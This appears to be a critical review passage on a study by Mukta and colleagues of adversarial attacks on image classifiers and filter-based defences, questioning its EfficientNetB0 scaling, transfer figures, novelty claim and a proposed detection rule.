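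A simpler explanation for the EfficientNetB0 results is that the perturbed pictures may have reached the network on the wrong numerical scale and been almost unrecognisable to it. This could explain why their PSNR was 4.56 decibels at every setting (a typical error of 59% of the full range), why the attack succeeded on every picture at the weakest setting, and why no filter made a difference. Mukta and colleagues attribute the constant PSNR to the network's internal scaling and exclude the network from their comparison of image quality, but keep it in their main result.

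The transfer results are also odd, because transferred attacks normally do worse than direct ones. Perturbations computed on MobileNetV2 fooled ResNet50 100% of the time, while those computed on ResNet50 itself fooled it 94.2% of the time at the weakest setting.

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes tests of such filters on ImageNet pictures with a MobileNet, which is a depthwise-separable network. Mukta and colleagues are therefore also mistaken in saying that nobody had tested the filters on this type of network before.

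### A detector that would flag the wrong pictures

Mukta and colleagues suggest using the filters for detection instead. The network classifies each picture x twice, before and after a filter d, and the detector flags it if the predicted probabilities p change by more than a threshold τ:

‖p(x) − p(d(x))‖₁ > τ

*Feature Squeezing* introduced this rule for networks on which a filter reverses the attack and leaves clean predictions mostly unchanged. Mukta and colleagues, however, report that filtering lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy on clean pictures by about 23 points on average across the settings they list, but hardly ever restored the correct prediction on attacked ones. If filtering leaves the predictions on attacked pictures unchanged, the rule would flag clean pictures and let attacked ones through.

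Reversing the rule, so that the detector flags every picture whose predicted class doesn't change, would not help much. Even with the 5×5 median filter, which disrupted clean pictures most, 55.2% of them kept their correct class, so the false positive rate would be at least 55%.

It is also unclear whether the attacked predictions stay the same, because the recovery figures include only pictures that return to the correct class. A prediction that moves from one wrong class to another looks like no change. Mukta and colleagues have not tested the detector and say it needs a full evaluation.

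The attack fooled both ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 more than 90% of the time, but the defence did not carry over from one network to the other. This gap in the defence's performance might be smaller for poisoned training data, because a trainer who filters the images also trains the network on the filtered versions. Mukta and colleagues used networks that had not been retrained to cope with any of the filters.
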